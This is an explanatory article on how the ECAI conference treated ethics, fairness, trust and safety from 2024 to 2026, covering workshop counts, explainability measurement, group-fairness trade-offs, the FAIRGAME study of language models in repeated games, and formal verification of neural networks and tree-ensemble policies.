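# Ethics, fairness, trust and safety at the ECAI conference, 2024 to 2026

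## The ECAI conference and what it files under ethics and trust

The European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) is a yearly research conference that covers all of AI, from logic and planning to computer vision and language models. It belongs to the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI), a federation of mostly national AI societies. The three latest editions took place in Santiago de Compostela in October 2024, Bologna in October 2025 and Bremen in August 2026. The Bremen edition was held jointly with the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), the oldest conference in the field. ECAI has treated ethics, fairness and trust as a separate subject area, alongside others such as machine learning and robotics. Their share of the programme is hard to establish, mostly because different people choose different parts of it.

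### EurAI and its conference

The ECAI series began with a summer conference that AISB, a British AI society, organised in Brighton in 1974, according to EurAI's *History of ECAI*. Three more AISB conferences followed, in Edinburgh, Hamburg and Amsterdam. The first meeting under the ECAI name took place in Orsay, near Paris, in 1982, with 282 registered attendees from 20 countries, according to EurAI's tribute to Wolfgang Bibel, the first chair of its board. The organisers of the 1984 conference in Pisa included the AISB meetings in their count and called theirs the sixth, and later conferences kept that numbering. ECAI met every two years until 2022 and has met yearly since 2023. It held joint conferences with IJCAI in 2018, 2022 and 2026. The 2026 conference, in Bremen, was the 35th IJCAI and the 29th ECAI, according to *#IJCAI-ECAI 2026* (2026), a post on AIhub, a news site for AI research.

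The parent body, EurAI, also began at Orsay, as the European Coordinating Committee for Artificial Intelligence. It took its present name in 2015. It lists 26 member societies, each with at least 25 people active in the field. Their general assembly elects a board every two years. EurAI's *About* page gives five objectives: promoting AI science and technology in Europe, promoting a European computer network, encouraging teaching, publishing a journal and sponsoring a biennial conference. Ethics is not among them, but the list is plainly old, since it still includes a computer network and a biennial conference.

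More recent publicity is no more explicit. IJCAI-ECAI 2026's *High Level Media Brief* (2026) describes ECAI as a flagship event of EurAI and a place to present scientific advances and discuss the direction of European research. The words "responsible" and "trustworthy" appear in the brief, but in its account of AI research in Bremen, the host city.

### Who chooses what

The main track, which consists of peer-reviewed research papers, makes up most of an edition. A programme committee of researchers reviews the papers under two programme chairs. Reviewing is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. According to the ECAI 2024 author guidance, every paper that met the formal requirements received at least three reviews. The criteria in ECAI 2025's *Call for Papers* are relevance, clarity, significance, originality, soundness, reproducibility, scholarship and quality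 of presentation. None of these favours one subject over another, so the number of fairness papers at an ECAI depends first on how many are submitted.

The Conference on Prestigious Applications of Intelligent Systems (PAIS) runs alongside ECAI and takes papers on AI in real use. It shares a proceedings volume with the main track, but it had a separate programme committee at ECAI 2025. The 2026 call for papers does not mention PAIS.

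Workshops are single-theme meetings held in the days before the main conference. Groups of researchers propose them, and the conference has much less control over their content. ECAI 2024 received 48 proposals and ended up with 36 workshops, an acceptance rate of about three in four, compared with fewer than one in four for main-track papers. ECAI 2025's *Call for Workshop Proposals* required proposers to supply the title, list of topics and format. Under that year's rules, the organisers of accepted workshops also sent out the call for papers, handled submissions and published the programme.

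A Workshop Program Committee chose the workshops for IJCAI-ECAI 2026 in Bremen. Its criteria included the interest of the topic to the expected audience, the balance of topics across all workshops, past attendance and the organisers' experience. It could also ask the proposers of overlapping workshops to merge them. This gave the conference some influence over the topics, but a workshop on AI safety is still weak evidence of the conference's own priorities, though good evidence that a group of people wanted to hold one and that the conference was willing to host it.

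Invited talks tell more about that, since the organisers pick the speakers. Each edition has a few keynotes, and in 2024 and 2025 there were also eight Frontiers in AI talks, short presentations of new results in one subfield, each with an invited paper in the proceedings. Of the four keynotes in AIhub's *Looking ahead to #ECAI2025* (2025), one had a title beginning "Trustworthy" and another a title beginning "Provably Robust". (Speakers presumably word their own titles, but the organisers knew whom they were inviting.)

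Panels enter the programme by different routes. According to the IJCAI-ECAI 2026 announcement, the public panel in Bremen on safe AI agents, systems that plan and act on people's behalf, had its own organising committee, led by Mark Maybury, and was linked to one of that year's workshops.

### How large the editions were

Endriss, Melo and colleagues (2024) report in the proceedings, *27th European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI 2024)*, that the Santiago conference accepted 544 main-track papers out of 2,344 submissions, or 23%. Submissions were up about 39% from the year before. Lynce, Murano and colleagues (2025) report in *ECAI 2025* that the Bologna conference received 3,266 abstracts, a new high, of which 2,667 became full papers. The acceptance rate was again 23%, or a little over 600 papers.

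Bremen accepted 858 of 6,342 full submissions (13.5%), according to GI's *IJCAI 2026* (2026), a daily report by the German Informatics Society, which helped to run the press office. This rate is not directly comparable with the 23% of earlier years, because the Bremen figure pools the main track with the special tracks, the survey track, the journal track and the demonstrations, while the 23% covers the main track alone.

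A bigger obstacle to comparison is that the joint edition ran on IJCAI's rules. The IJCAI-ECAI 2026 call places the conference under IJCAI's guidelines and ethics policy, and IJCAI publishes the papers and keeps the copyright. The organisers also introduced a fee of 100 dollars per submission, waived for papers whose authors had nothing else under review there. IJCAI draws on researchers worldwide and has its own history and habits. If Bremen had more on some subject than Bologna did, the cause may be a change in European research, a change in AI everywhere, or IJCAI's involvement. We cannot tell which from the programme alone, so we cannot attribute its choices to ECAI alone.

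### What counts as "Fairness, Ethics, and Trust"

ECAI's 2024 topic list has more than 200 topics in 13 areas. The first area, "Fairness, Ethics, and Trust", has 19 named topics and an "Other" entry. Some topics are properties one might want in a system: accountability, transparency, trust, fairness and bias, privacy and security, and explainability, which has one entry for machine learning and another for everything else. Others concern AI's regulation and its wider effects, such as law and regulation, standards and certification, social good, societal impacts and environmental impacts. Responsible AI is also listed. The philosophical topics are machine ethics, morality and value-based AI, philosophical foundations, consciousness and philosophy of mind, and robot rights. "Safety and Robustness" is just one of the 19 topics.

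Much that a newcomer would look for under ethics or safety is somewhere else on the list.

| Area in the 2024 list | Related topics in that area |
|---|---|
| Humans and AI | Learning Human Values and Preferences; Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback; Human-in-the-loop Systems |
| Knowledge Representation and Reasoning | Verification |
| Machine Learning | Adversarial Learning and Robustness; Privacy-Aware Machine Learning |
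| Computer Vision | Adversarial Attacks on CV Systems; Explainability in Computer Vision |
| Natural Language Processing | Adversarial Attacks on NLP Systems; Interpretability and Analysis of NLP Models |
| Data Mining | Privacy in Data Mining |
| Multiagent Systems | Fair Division; Computational Social Choice |
| Multidisciplinary Topics | Philosophy and Ethics; Cyber Security and Privacy |

Verification means proving that a system has a stated property, for instance that a controller never steers a vehicle into a wall. It contributes directly to safety, but ECAI put it with logic and reasoning because its methods come from that field. Reinforcement learning with human feedback trains a model using people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it to make language models behave as people want, and ECAI put it with human-machine interaction.

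None of the topic names includes the word "alignment", the usual name elsewhere for the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. ECAI may still have had alignment papers in 2024, since an author could have filed one under human values, human feedback, or safety and robustness. But the list was meant to identify fields with their own pools of reviewers, so the omission suggests that the organisers did not treat alignment as one of them.

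ECAI used the topics to match papers with reviewers. It asked authors to pick two or more and let them pick across areas, so the topics work as tags. A paper that proves a neural network robust might be tagged with both "Verification" and "Safety and Robustness", or with no topic from the ethics area if its author wanted logicians to review it.

The 2025 call kept the area "Fairness, Ethics, and Trust". It added "Game Theory and Economic Paradigms", which brought the list from 13 areas in 2024 to 14, and did not divide the areas further. For 2026, authors chose up to three keywords from a list on the submission site, and the call itself names no such areas. However, the IJCAI-ECAI 2026 call for the special track on AI and social good includes a similar theme, "AI Ethics, Fairness, and Bias Mitigation". IJCAI was already using a similar grouping before the joint edition. The entry *33rd IJCAI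 2024* (2024) in dblp, a computer science bibliography, has a section of that year's papers under "AI Ethics, Trust, Fairness". Neither this heading nor ECAI's includes "safety".

There appears to be no official count of the papers in the area. The *Accepted Papers* lists for ECAI 2024 and ECAI 2025 give each paper's number, title and authors, but not its topics. Agell, Costa and colleagues (2026) include a chart of ECAI 2024 papers by topic in *History of Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, but it is not an official count. They made it to compare ECAI with the conference of the Catalan AI society, whose history they were writing.

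Sorting the papers by title would require a judgement call every few lines. For example, *TSFool*, the second paper on the 2024 list, presents a way to attack a model by altering time-series data almost imperceptibly. It could go under safety and robustness, adversarial learning, or both. A percentage based on hundreds of such decisions would look far more exact than it was.

### Counting workshops by title

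Workshop titles are fewer and easier to check, provided the rule for grouping them is fixed beforehand. The first group includes every title that contains "ethics", "fairness", "bias", "trust", "safety" or "compliance", or a related form such as "safe" or "trustworthy". The second includes titles that mention explanation or explainable AI. The first group excludes "fair division" because it is the mathematics of dividing goods among claimants, and ECAI lists it under multiagent systems.

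ECAI 2024's *Workshops* page has 36 entries. ECAI 2025 listed 56 workshops, and IJCAI-ECAI 2026 listed 40 but cancelled one, leaving 39. The days in the table are the total of the workshops' scheduled lengths.

| Edition | Workshops | Ethics, fairness, bias, trust, safety or compliance | Explanation or explainable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Santiago de Compostela | 36 | 5 (5.5 days) | 4 (3.5 days) |
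| 2025, Bologna | 56 | 2 (1.5 days) | 7 (6.5 days) |
| 2026, Bremen, joint with IJCAI | 39 | 6 (7.5 days) | 2 (3 days) |

The first group's share of workshops fell from 14% in 2024 to 4% in 2025, then rose to 15% in 2026. Including fair division would raise the 2026 figure to 7 of 39, or 18%. The 2025 edition, in Bologna, had by far the most workshops, but only AEQUITAS, on fairness and bias, and TRUST-AI, a European workshop on trustworthy AI, met the rule. "Safe" or "safety" appears in one title in 2024, none in 2025 and four of the six in 2026. Those four cover subjects from AI agents and generated content to physical machines.

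The dip is somewhat less solid than it looks in the table. If the rule also includes transparency, privacy and reliability, the counts become 6, 5 and 7. Bologna still has the lowest share, at 9%, but the gap is much smaller.

Some of the movement between columns is only relabelling. Hendrik Baier and Yingqian Zhang helped to organise a workshop on trustworthy sequential decision-making in 2024 and one on evaluating explainable AI and complex decision-making in 2025. The count shifted from one column to the other, although their interest in how machines make decisions continued. Value engineering, the attempt to build human values into AI systems, had workshops in 2024 and 2026, but only the first counts, because its title also contained "Compliance". Part of the fall in the last column comes from a merger, as the 2025 workshops on explainable AI in space and in medicine became one joint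 event in 2026.

Counting by title also leaves out relevant work. Bologna had a workshop on AI and formal verification that meets neither rule, although proofs about a system's behaviour are a standard approach to safety. The count also doesn't measure how many papers a workshop accepted, how good they were or how many people came. TRUST-AI counts once in each of 2025 and 2026, although it lasted half a day in Bologna and two days in Bremen.

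## Trustworthiness, explanation and fairness

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people hold towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. A doctor who follows a diagnostic program's advice without checking it trusts the program, but the program is trustworthy only if it merits that reliance. People may trust a bad chatbot because it writes fluently, or distrust a good one because of something they read in the news.

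The TRUST-AI workshop first met in Bologna in 2025 and dealt mainly with trustworthiness. Its call for papers started from trustworthy AI "grounded in an AI risk management approach", as NIST (the US standards agency) and ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) recommend. Roughly, the developer lists the ways a system could do harm, estimates how likely and how bad each one is, reduces the worst ones and keeps checking after release. The organisers also considered the system's business impact and its compliance with ethical and legal requirements.

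This gives engineers a definite task, but they can't decide alone how much risk is acceptable, or to whom. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program and a patient who gets a wrong diagnosis from it may well disagree.

The workshop drew 60 submissions, according to the *Preface to the Proceedings of TRUST-AI 2025*, of which 49 were short papers and the rest position papers. TRUST-AI accepted 37 short papers and 8 position papers. That is three in four, a far higher rate than on ECAI's main track. Only seven of the short papers got through without revision, while 15 needed minor changes and 15 major ones. (The workshop's site gives its length as a day and a half, not the half day in ECAI's own list.)

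Of the 45 titles on TRUST-AI's list of accepted papers, 17 contain "trustworthy" or "trustworthiness". Six, including one of those 17, contain "trust" or "distrust" as a separate word, not counting a platform's name. One of the six papers, by Agnese Chiatti and colleagues, is about a workshop they held with users on trust in vision-language models, which handle both images and text. Much of the rest looks like engineering, such as detecting made-up facts in a language model's output or removing the influence of selected training data from a generative model.

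Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues object to how the field uses the word "trust" in one of the six papers, *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*. They compare how computer science, sociology, philosophy and law treat trust, with a specialist writing on each. The strongest objection comes from the philosophy section, which defines trusting someone as relying on them to be both competent and willing to do something, at some risk to oneself. If they fail, they have betrayed you, whereas you would only be disappointed if a shelf collapsed. On this account, an AI system has no will of the required kind, so people can rely on it but can't properly trust it. They can trust its designers, developers and deployers, who can answer for what goes wrong.

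For the computer science part, the difficulty is measuring responsible AI. The paper lists six dimensions, and researchers have established measures for aspects of four: fairness, explainability, privacy and security. They can only partly measure the other two, trustworthy behaviour and human-centredness. Improving one property can also worsen another, since a more robust model may be less accurate and a privacy guarantee may make explanation harder.

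The philosophical objection applies more to the word "trustworthy" than to the practice, since many of the workshop's papers would lose nothing by saying "reliable" instead. The objection does matter for accountability, because no test of a system can show that anybody will answer for its failures. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues propose treating trust as a "boundary concept", a term loose enough for several disciplines to use together without agreeing on a definition. This suits a workshop but is less useful to an official who has to decide whether a particular system passes. *RAI in Bologna*, a short account by three participants (Krutský, Němeček and Peleška, 2025), confirms that people from different disciplines struggled to agree on a vocabulary.

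The second edition, in Bremen, was somewhat smaller. According to the *Preface to the Proceedings of TRUST-AI 2026*, the organisers received 45 submissions and sent 38 to reviewers, including 30 short papers. They accepted 22 of those, all after revisions. Language models and agents were more prominent than in Bologna, with new sessions on trustworthy agents and on detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and a group exercise on general-purpose AI in office work. TRUST-AI also defined trustworthy AI more loosely. Its 2026 call described risk management as a way in which trustworthy AI "may be achieved and managed", and no longer listed certification as a topic.

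### Explanation and how to measure it

Explanation had more workshops in Bologna than ethics, fairness, trust and safety combined, probably for three reasons. First, the most accurate models are often ones nobody can interpret, and every subfield that uses them has its own version of this problem, whether its data are satellite images or medical records. Second, the EU's AI Act treats transparency as a basic principle. Third, explanation suits computer scientists because a doctoral student can build a new explanation method, while a question such as what society owes a rejected loan applicant can't be answered by building something.

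Many methods explain a trained model using only its inputs and outputs. LIME, for example, makes small changes to one input, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the input's features. Either might attribute a loan refusal mostly to low income and a little to a short employment history.

The right kind of explanation depends on its purpose. A faithful explanation reflects what the model computed, and one can test this by changing the features it ranks highest and checking whether the model's output changes. A stable explanation changes little between nearly identical inputs. A useful one helps people do something, such as notice when the system is wrong. These aims can conflict. For example, readers may like a short, simple explanation because it omits most of what happened inside the model.

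An invited talk at MAI-XAI, a Bologna workshop on interactive explanation, discussed research in which AI systems debate a question and a separate judge decides the outcome. According to the abstract in *Invited Speakers*, such a debate gives a justification for the outcome but doesn't faithfully explain it, because the judge has its own way of deciding. The speaker proposed computational argumentation, which uses formal rules to determine which arguments hold up against counterarguments.

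According to the abstract of *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), a paper from outside ECAI, there are many metrics for explanation quality, but their practical applicability is unclear. Nava Tintarev of Maastricht University addressed this problem in Bologna in "Measuring Explanation Quality — a Path Forward", which AIhub lists among the 2025 Frontiers in AI talks.

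Tintarev had also spoken about replication at a seminar on evaluating explanations, whose report Daly, Stumpf and Teso edited. The talk used the case of group recommender systems, which suggest, say, one film for several people. Tintarev described a study that measured understanding by how well people performed a task and how well they thought they understood. These measures can disagree, so a study that only asks users whether an explanation was clear may favour persuasive writing. At the same seminar, Simone Stumpf gave a talk called "Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?" (XAI is short for explainable AI).

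The seminar's organisers wanted researchers to fit both the criteria and the measurements to each use. This seems right, but if a radiologist and a loan applicant need different tests, a method that does best on one may fail on the other, so nobody can publish a single ranking of methods.

Przemysław Biecek's talk in the same series offered a way to divide up the work. In the accompanying paper, Biecek and Samek (2025), in *Model Science*, propose a discipline that studies trained models in the way that data science studies data. It has four parts:

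- Verification evaluates the model under strict protocols suited to its context.
- Explanation explores the model's internal operations.
- Control steers its behaviour, with alignment techniques among others.
- Interface covers the interactive and visual tools that help people judge how far to rely on the model.

The paper usefully separates explanation from interface. Under this scheme, an account of a network's internal workings that is correct but useless to a patient would be a good explanation with a poor interface. The paper offers a framework and does not settle which measure to use for either.

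In ECAI 2025's *Frontiers in AI*, Emir Demirović gave a talk whose title begins "Synthesise Things You Can Understand Using Search". It pointed to a way to avoid some of the dispute. If a computer can find a model small enough for a person to read, the model serves as its own explanation. Nobody then needs to ask whether a second model describes it faithfully, though it is still unclear whether the reader has understood it.

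### Group fairness and sufficiency

Group fairness compares how a system treats groups of people, such as men and women. One criterion is that the groups get favourable decisions equally often, and another is that the system makes mistakes about them equally often. A third, sufficiency, is that among people with the same score, the outcome is equally frequent in every group. In symbols, with Y for the outcome, S for the score and G for the group, P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) for every score s.

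A good argument for sufficiency is that without it, a score of 0.8 would mean different things for different groups, and anyone using the scores would have a reason to look up each person's group before acting. But sufficiency doesn't guarantee equal error rates, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose a system gives each person in two groups of 100 a score of either 0.8 or 0.2. The scores are accurate in both groups, so the outcome occurs for 80% of people with the high score and 20% of those with the low one. Group A has far more high scores than group B. The system predicts the outcome for everyone with a high score.

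| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scores / low scores | 50 / 50 | 10 / 90 |
| Outcome occurs among high scores | 40 (80%) | 8 (80%) |
| Outcome occurs among low scores | 10 (20%) | 18 (20%) |
| Total for whom it occurs | 50 | 26 |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 2 of 74 (2.7%) |
| False negative rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 18 of 26 (69%) |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who the system wrongly predicted would have it. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who the system missed. Sufficiency holds exactly, but the system misses 69% of people with the outcome in group B and 20% in group A.

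Which group is treated worse depends on what the score is used for. If it predicts whether someone will repay a loan, group B has the stronger complaint, because the bank turns away 18 of the 26 people in that group who would have repaid. If it predicts whether someone will commit another crime, and a high score keeps them in prison, group A has the stronger complaint, because 10 of the 50 people in that group who would not reoffend stay in prison, compared with 2 of 74 in group B.

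Better engineering can shrink these gaps but can't generally remove them. Call the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs *p*, and the share of positive predictions that are correct *v*. Simple counting then gives:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − false negative rate)

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B it is (26/74) × 0.25 × (8/26), or 2.7%. Sufficiency makes *v* equal in the two groups here, at 0.8. If *p* differs between them, the groups cannot share both error rates, as long as high scores are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Somebody has to make the non-technical choice of which kind of equality to give up.

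### Reaching sufficiency by reweighting

In *Enhancing Fairness Through Reweighting*, a main-track paper at Santiago, Zhao and colleagues (2024) chose sufficiency and looked for a way to train neural networks to satisfy it. They started from invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which aims to train a model whose last step, from internal features to prediction, is the best possible one for every group at once. If it is, outcomes are equally frequent in every group for a given set of features, which is sufficiency.

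In practice, developers usually add a penalty to the training objective. The penalty grows when one group's predictions would improve if the last step changed for that group alone. This method fails for large networks because they have enough adjustable parameters to push the penalty to zero on the training data and still depend on misleading features. The paper's example is ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 11.4 million parameters, trained on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces.

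So Zhao and colleagues applied the criterion to the data instead, through two nested loops:

1. The inner loop trains the network in the ordinary way, except that each training example has a weight that determines how much an error on it counts.
2. The outer loop checks the trained network against the IRM criterion and adjusts the weights to improve the result. The inner loop then trains again.

A network that sorts faces by hair colour may learn to use sex as a shortcut if most of the blond people in its data are women. Giving the blond men more weight makes the mistakes this shortcut causes count for more in training. The outer loop searches for such weights automatically. It sets at most one number per photograph, instead of 11.4 million parameters, so it has far fewer ways to satisfy the criterion by accident. The method also works with any network design, since it changes only how much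 each example counts.

Even if the method worked perfectly, it would not change the gap in the table above. The method makes scores mean the same thing across groups, and the table shows how much errors can still differ between groups when that is true.

Success on a dataset like CelebA may not carry over to other settings. Researchers in fair machine learning often pick datasets because they are popular or convenient, and a small number dominate the field. These cover only some of the situations in which people would use the methods, and it remains unclear which properties of the data make a method succeed or fail. If one method beats another on five datasets, a hospital still can't know which to use on a sixth. Mykola Pechenizkiy of Eindhoven University of Technology addressed this gap in understanding in his Frontiers talk in Bologna, "From Benchmarking to Understanding FairML".

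### The AEQUITAS workshops

ECAI's regular venue for this research is the AEQUITAS workshop. Calegari, Dignum and O'Sullivan (2024) report in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Fairness and Bias in AI* that 17 of 35 submitted papers were accepted for the Santiago volume, a stricter selection than at TRUST-AI. The one-day workshop had 19 paper presentations, according to its *Workshop Program*. A few had little obvious connection with fairness, including one on summarising videos and one on evaluating forecasts.

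Most of the others went beyond the two-group case. Duong and Conrad dealt with data that have several protected attributes, such as sex and ethnicity. Giuliani and colleagues considered continuous attributes, such as age, which have no ready-made groups to compare. Sosto and Barrón-Cedeño built QueerBench to measure how far language models discriminate against queer identities. In an invited talk, Virginia Dignum presented a series of "AI paradoxes", one of which, according to AEQUITAS's *Invited Talks*, concerned the difficulty of achieving true fairness with AI.

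The third edition took place in Bologna on 26 October 2025. Calegari, Arora and Dignum (2026) published its papers the following January in *Proceedings of the 3rd Workshop on Fairness and Bias in AI*. Topics in the AEQUITAS 2025 call for papers included "impossibility results", such as the equation above, auditing tools, legal perspectives and cultural representation.

### FAIRGAME and another meaning of bias

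FAIRGAME ("Framework for AI Agents Bias Recognition using Game Theory"), the best-known "bias" paper of the Bologna conference, is not about fairness, although its title suggests it is. It was one of three main-track papers to win an outstanding paper award, according to AIhub's *Winners of the #ECAI2025 outstanding paper awards announced* (2025). The other two were on planning and logic.

In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) built software that makes language models play games against each other. The user supplies a file with the payoffs and the players' traits, and a text template describing the game. In every round, the program gives each model the rules and the history so far, then records its choice.

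The main game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The numbers are penalties, so lower is better.

| Version | Both defect | One defects, the other cooperates | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 6 each | 0 for the defector, 10 for the other | 2 each |
| Harsh | 8 each | 0 for the defector, 10 for the other | 5 each |
| Mild | 8 each | 0 for the defector, 10 for the other | 2 each |

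In a single round of the first game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the second game, the Battle of the Sexes, the players get nothing unless they choose the same option. They get 10 and 7 if both choose the first option, and 7 and 10 if both choose the second.

The players were Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 (which the results section calls GPT-4o), in the versions available in February 2025. They played in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. The researchers told each player to be either cooperative or selfish, and in half the games they told both players how many rounds there would be. Each game lasted ten rounds and each set-up ran ten times, for a total of 72,000 decisions.

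In most settings of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players leaned towards defection, as theory predicts. They defected more in the harsh version and less in the mild one. Defection in the harsh version is not necessarily selfish, because two players who take turns defecting average 5 each, the same as steady cooperators. Claude and Llama became more cooperative as the rounds went on. In the Battle of the Sexes, Claude coordinated almost perfectly by the end, while Llama remained largely uncoordinated.

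Other results departed from theory. If both players know which round is last, each has a reason to defect in it because they can't be punished later. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Yet penalties fell when the models knew the number of rounds, except when both players were selfish. Language also affected the penalties, although the payoffs were the same in every language. Penalties were generally lower in English and stayed high in Mandarin and Vietnamese, especially for Mistral.

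Buscemi and colleagues also scored each model on four measures: variation between repeated runs, inconsistency across languages, sensitivity to payoffs and variation between rounds. They divided each score by the highest one, so the results only compare these four models with each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama was the most stable overall, Mistral varied most between runs and between rounds, and GPT-4o was the most sensitive to payoffs. The paper treats a high score as bad on all four measures, which is odd for sensitivity to payoffs, since a sensible player of a repeated game should respond to what is at stake.

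The models' familiarity with the games makes these results harder to interpret. When the researchers disguised the Prisoner's Dilemma as a story about plane-crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together, cooperation stayed high, but the models recognised the game when asked. They may have been disposed to cooperate, or they may have been repeating what they had read about the dilemma, and the experiment can't show which.

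"Bias" here therefore means a departure from the play that game theory predicts, or a change in play when something irrelevant changes, such as the language. It does not mean unequal treatment of groups of people. The players were called "agent1" and "agent2", with no sex, ethnicity or age, and nobody gained or lost by the result. The authors list gender, race, age and nationality as future work. A follow-up, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), instead added a game with more than two players and used machine learning to recognise strategies.

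La Malfa and colleagues had come closer to the usual meaning of fairness at AEQUITAS in 2024, with a paper on using protected attributes to assess fairness among multiple agents. FAIRGAME's language results could become a fairness problem in that sense if people sent AI agents to negotiate for them, each in its owner's language. Vietnamese speakers would be treated unequally as a group if their agents regularly got worse terms than those of English speakers. The published experiment compared games in one language with games in another, so it doesn't show what would happen if agents using different languages played each other.

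## Safety: verified behaviour, human values and AI agents

"Safety" had at least three meanings at these conferences. In formal verification, a safe system is one that provably stays within a written specification. In work on human values, it is one that acts as people would want, which raises the question of whose wishes count. In work on AI agents, it is one that does no harm when it talks to people, makes plans or moves around without supervision. A system can be safe in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a pharmacy robot may be proven never to hit anyone with its arm and still hand out the wrong medicine.

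### Local robustness

A formal proof covers every input in a given range, whereas tests cover only the inputs tried. For a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, the property usually proved is local robustness. In *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, the slides of a talk in Amsterdam, Kwiatkowska (2025) defines a classifier as locally robust in a region around an input if it puts every input in that region in the same category as the original. In one of her examples of failure, a network mistook a red traffic light for a green one after a single pixel was changed.

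Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 is positive and "no" when it is negative. At the point (2, 1) the score is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so the output is "yes". If each input can change by up to e, the worst case lowers x₁ by e, which lowers the score by 2e, and raises x₂ by e, which lowers it by another e. The score is therefore at least 2 − 3e, so the output stays "yes" for any e below 2/3. At exactly 2/3, the worst case is the point (4/3, 5/3), where the score is 0. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, which testing them one by one could not do.

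A neural network is harder to verify because it has many layers of such sums, usually with a nonlinear function applied after each one. The most common function replaces negative numbers with zero. If a neuron's sum could be positive or negative within the region, an exact proof has to cover both cases, and n such neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations.

Most tools avoid this by calculating upper and lower bounds for each layer and using them to calculate the bounds for the next. The bounds are always valid but can be very loose. Suppose two neurons always hold the same number, between 0 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second. The true output is always 0, but a tool that bounds each neuron separately gets a range from −1 to 1. If the decision is the same across the whole range, this proves that the decision can't change. If it isn't, the network may be fragile or the bounds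 may be too loose.

Marta Kwiatkowska of the University of Oxford gave a keynote in Bologna, "Provably Robust Artificial Intelligence? A Formal Methods Perspective". According to the abstract in ECAI's *Keynote Speakers*, it dealt with adversarial attacks, poisoning (tampering with the training data) and strategic behaviour. In her Amsterdam slides from five months earlier, she describes methods that estimate the share of inputs for which a property holds, which is useful when a full proof fails. But she reports "limited scalability" on a set of small medical images used to detect pneumonia, and says that the take-up of certification lags behind the growing complexity of models.

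### Neural proofs

Local robustness concerns a single decision, but a controller for a drone or a power grid makes thousands in a row, each affecting the next. Alessandro Abate, also of Oxford, addressed this problem in a Frontiers in AI talk in Bologna. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) sets out the approach, which relies on certificates. A certificate is a function of the system's state that, if it meets certain conditions, proves that the system has a given property.

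To prove that a program eventually stops, one can look for a quantity that falls at every step and reaches its minimum where the program ends. If a program keeps subtracting 1 from a positive whole number until it reaches 0, the number itself is such a quantity. To prove that a physical system settles down, engineers use a Lyapunov function, which, like stored energy, is lowest at the resting point and falls along every nearby path. If a system halves its distance x from the target at each step, x² is a Lyapunov function because it falls to a quarter of its value each time.

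Engineers usually design such functions by hand, often from the physics of the system. Abate's method instead trains a neural network to serve as one, using samples of the system's behaviour, until the network meets the conditions on those samples. A solver, a program that checks whether logical and arithmetical constraints can all be satisfied, then searches the whole state space for a state where the network breaks a condition. If it finds one, training can resume with that state included. If it proves there are none, the property is proved.

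This approach is attractive because nobody has to trust the network. The network only proposes the certificate, and the guarantee comes from the solver's check. Giacobbe (2025) points out in *Neural certificates* that checking a certificate is much simpler than finding one. The same process can also train a controller and its certificate together.

However, the proof applies to a mathematical model of the system. Abate notes that engineers may know such models only partly, and that an AI component in a model may be a black box. A proof about a car does not cover icy roads if the equations leave out ice.

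### Verifying policies made of trees

*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, a main-track paper at Santiago by Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, used a different kind of model, one that is easier to verify. It studied policies, which are rules that choose an action in every state, made up of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state and produces a number. The policy adds up the numbers for each action and chooses the action with the highest total. The researchers wanted to know whether such a policy could ever lead from a permitted starting state to an unsafe one.

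There are usually too many states to check one by one, so the method groups them according to a few true-or-false statements, such as "the truck is empty". It draws an arrow from one group to another if the policy would move at least one state in the first group to a state in the second. If no chain of arrows leads from the start to an unsafe group, the policy is safe. Such a chain may be a false alarm, because one arrow may lead to one state in a group while the next arrow starts from a different state in it. The program then adds statements that split the groups more finely and tries again.

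Every possible arrow requires a query to a solver. Jain and colleagues used Veritas, which is built for tree ensembles. It accepts only limits on single variables, such as "x is between 1 and 3", but the queries also include conditions that link variables, such as y − x = 3. To handle these, the researchers added trees to the policy. Whenever a state breaks the condition, these trees lower the total of the action in question by the difference between the highest and lowest possible totals, so the policy can't choose it.

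They trained the trees to imitate neural networks and gave each verification run up to 12 hours. The tasks included stacking blocks, delivering packages, steering a small robot and storing aircraft parts, the last based on a logistics problem at Airbus. The main results were:

- Except on the smallest block-stacking tasks, Veritas was at least ten times as fast as two general-purpose solvers.
- The trees nearly always chose the same action as the network they imitated and performed about as well, although the aircraft-parts task was sometimes an exception.
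- Verifying the trees was often orders of magnitude faster than verifying the networks. In several cases it took seconds for the trees, while the run for the network hit the 12-hour limit.
- Against nuXmv, an established verification tool, the results were mixed, with the new method ahead on about half the benchmarks.

In the robot task, the researchers also trained trees to imitate a network that sometimes drove into a wall. The trees were safe because at the last step they turned instead of moving forward. The researchers call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training rewarded it. It shows why one has to verify the imitation itself, since a copy may be safer or more dangerous than the original.

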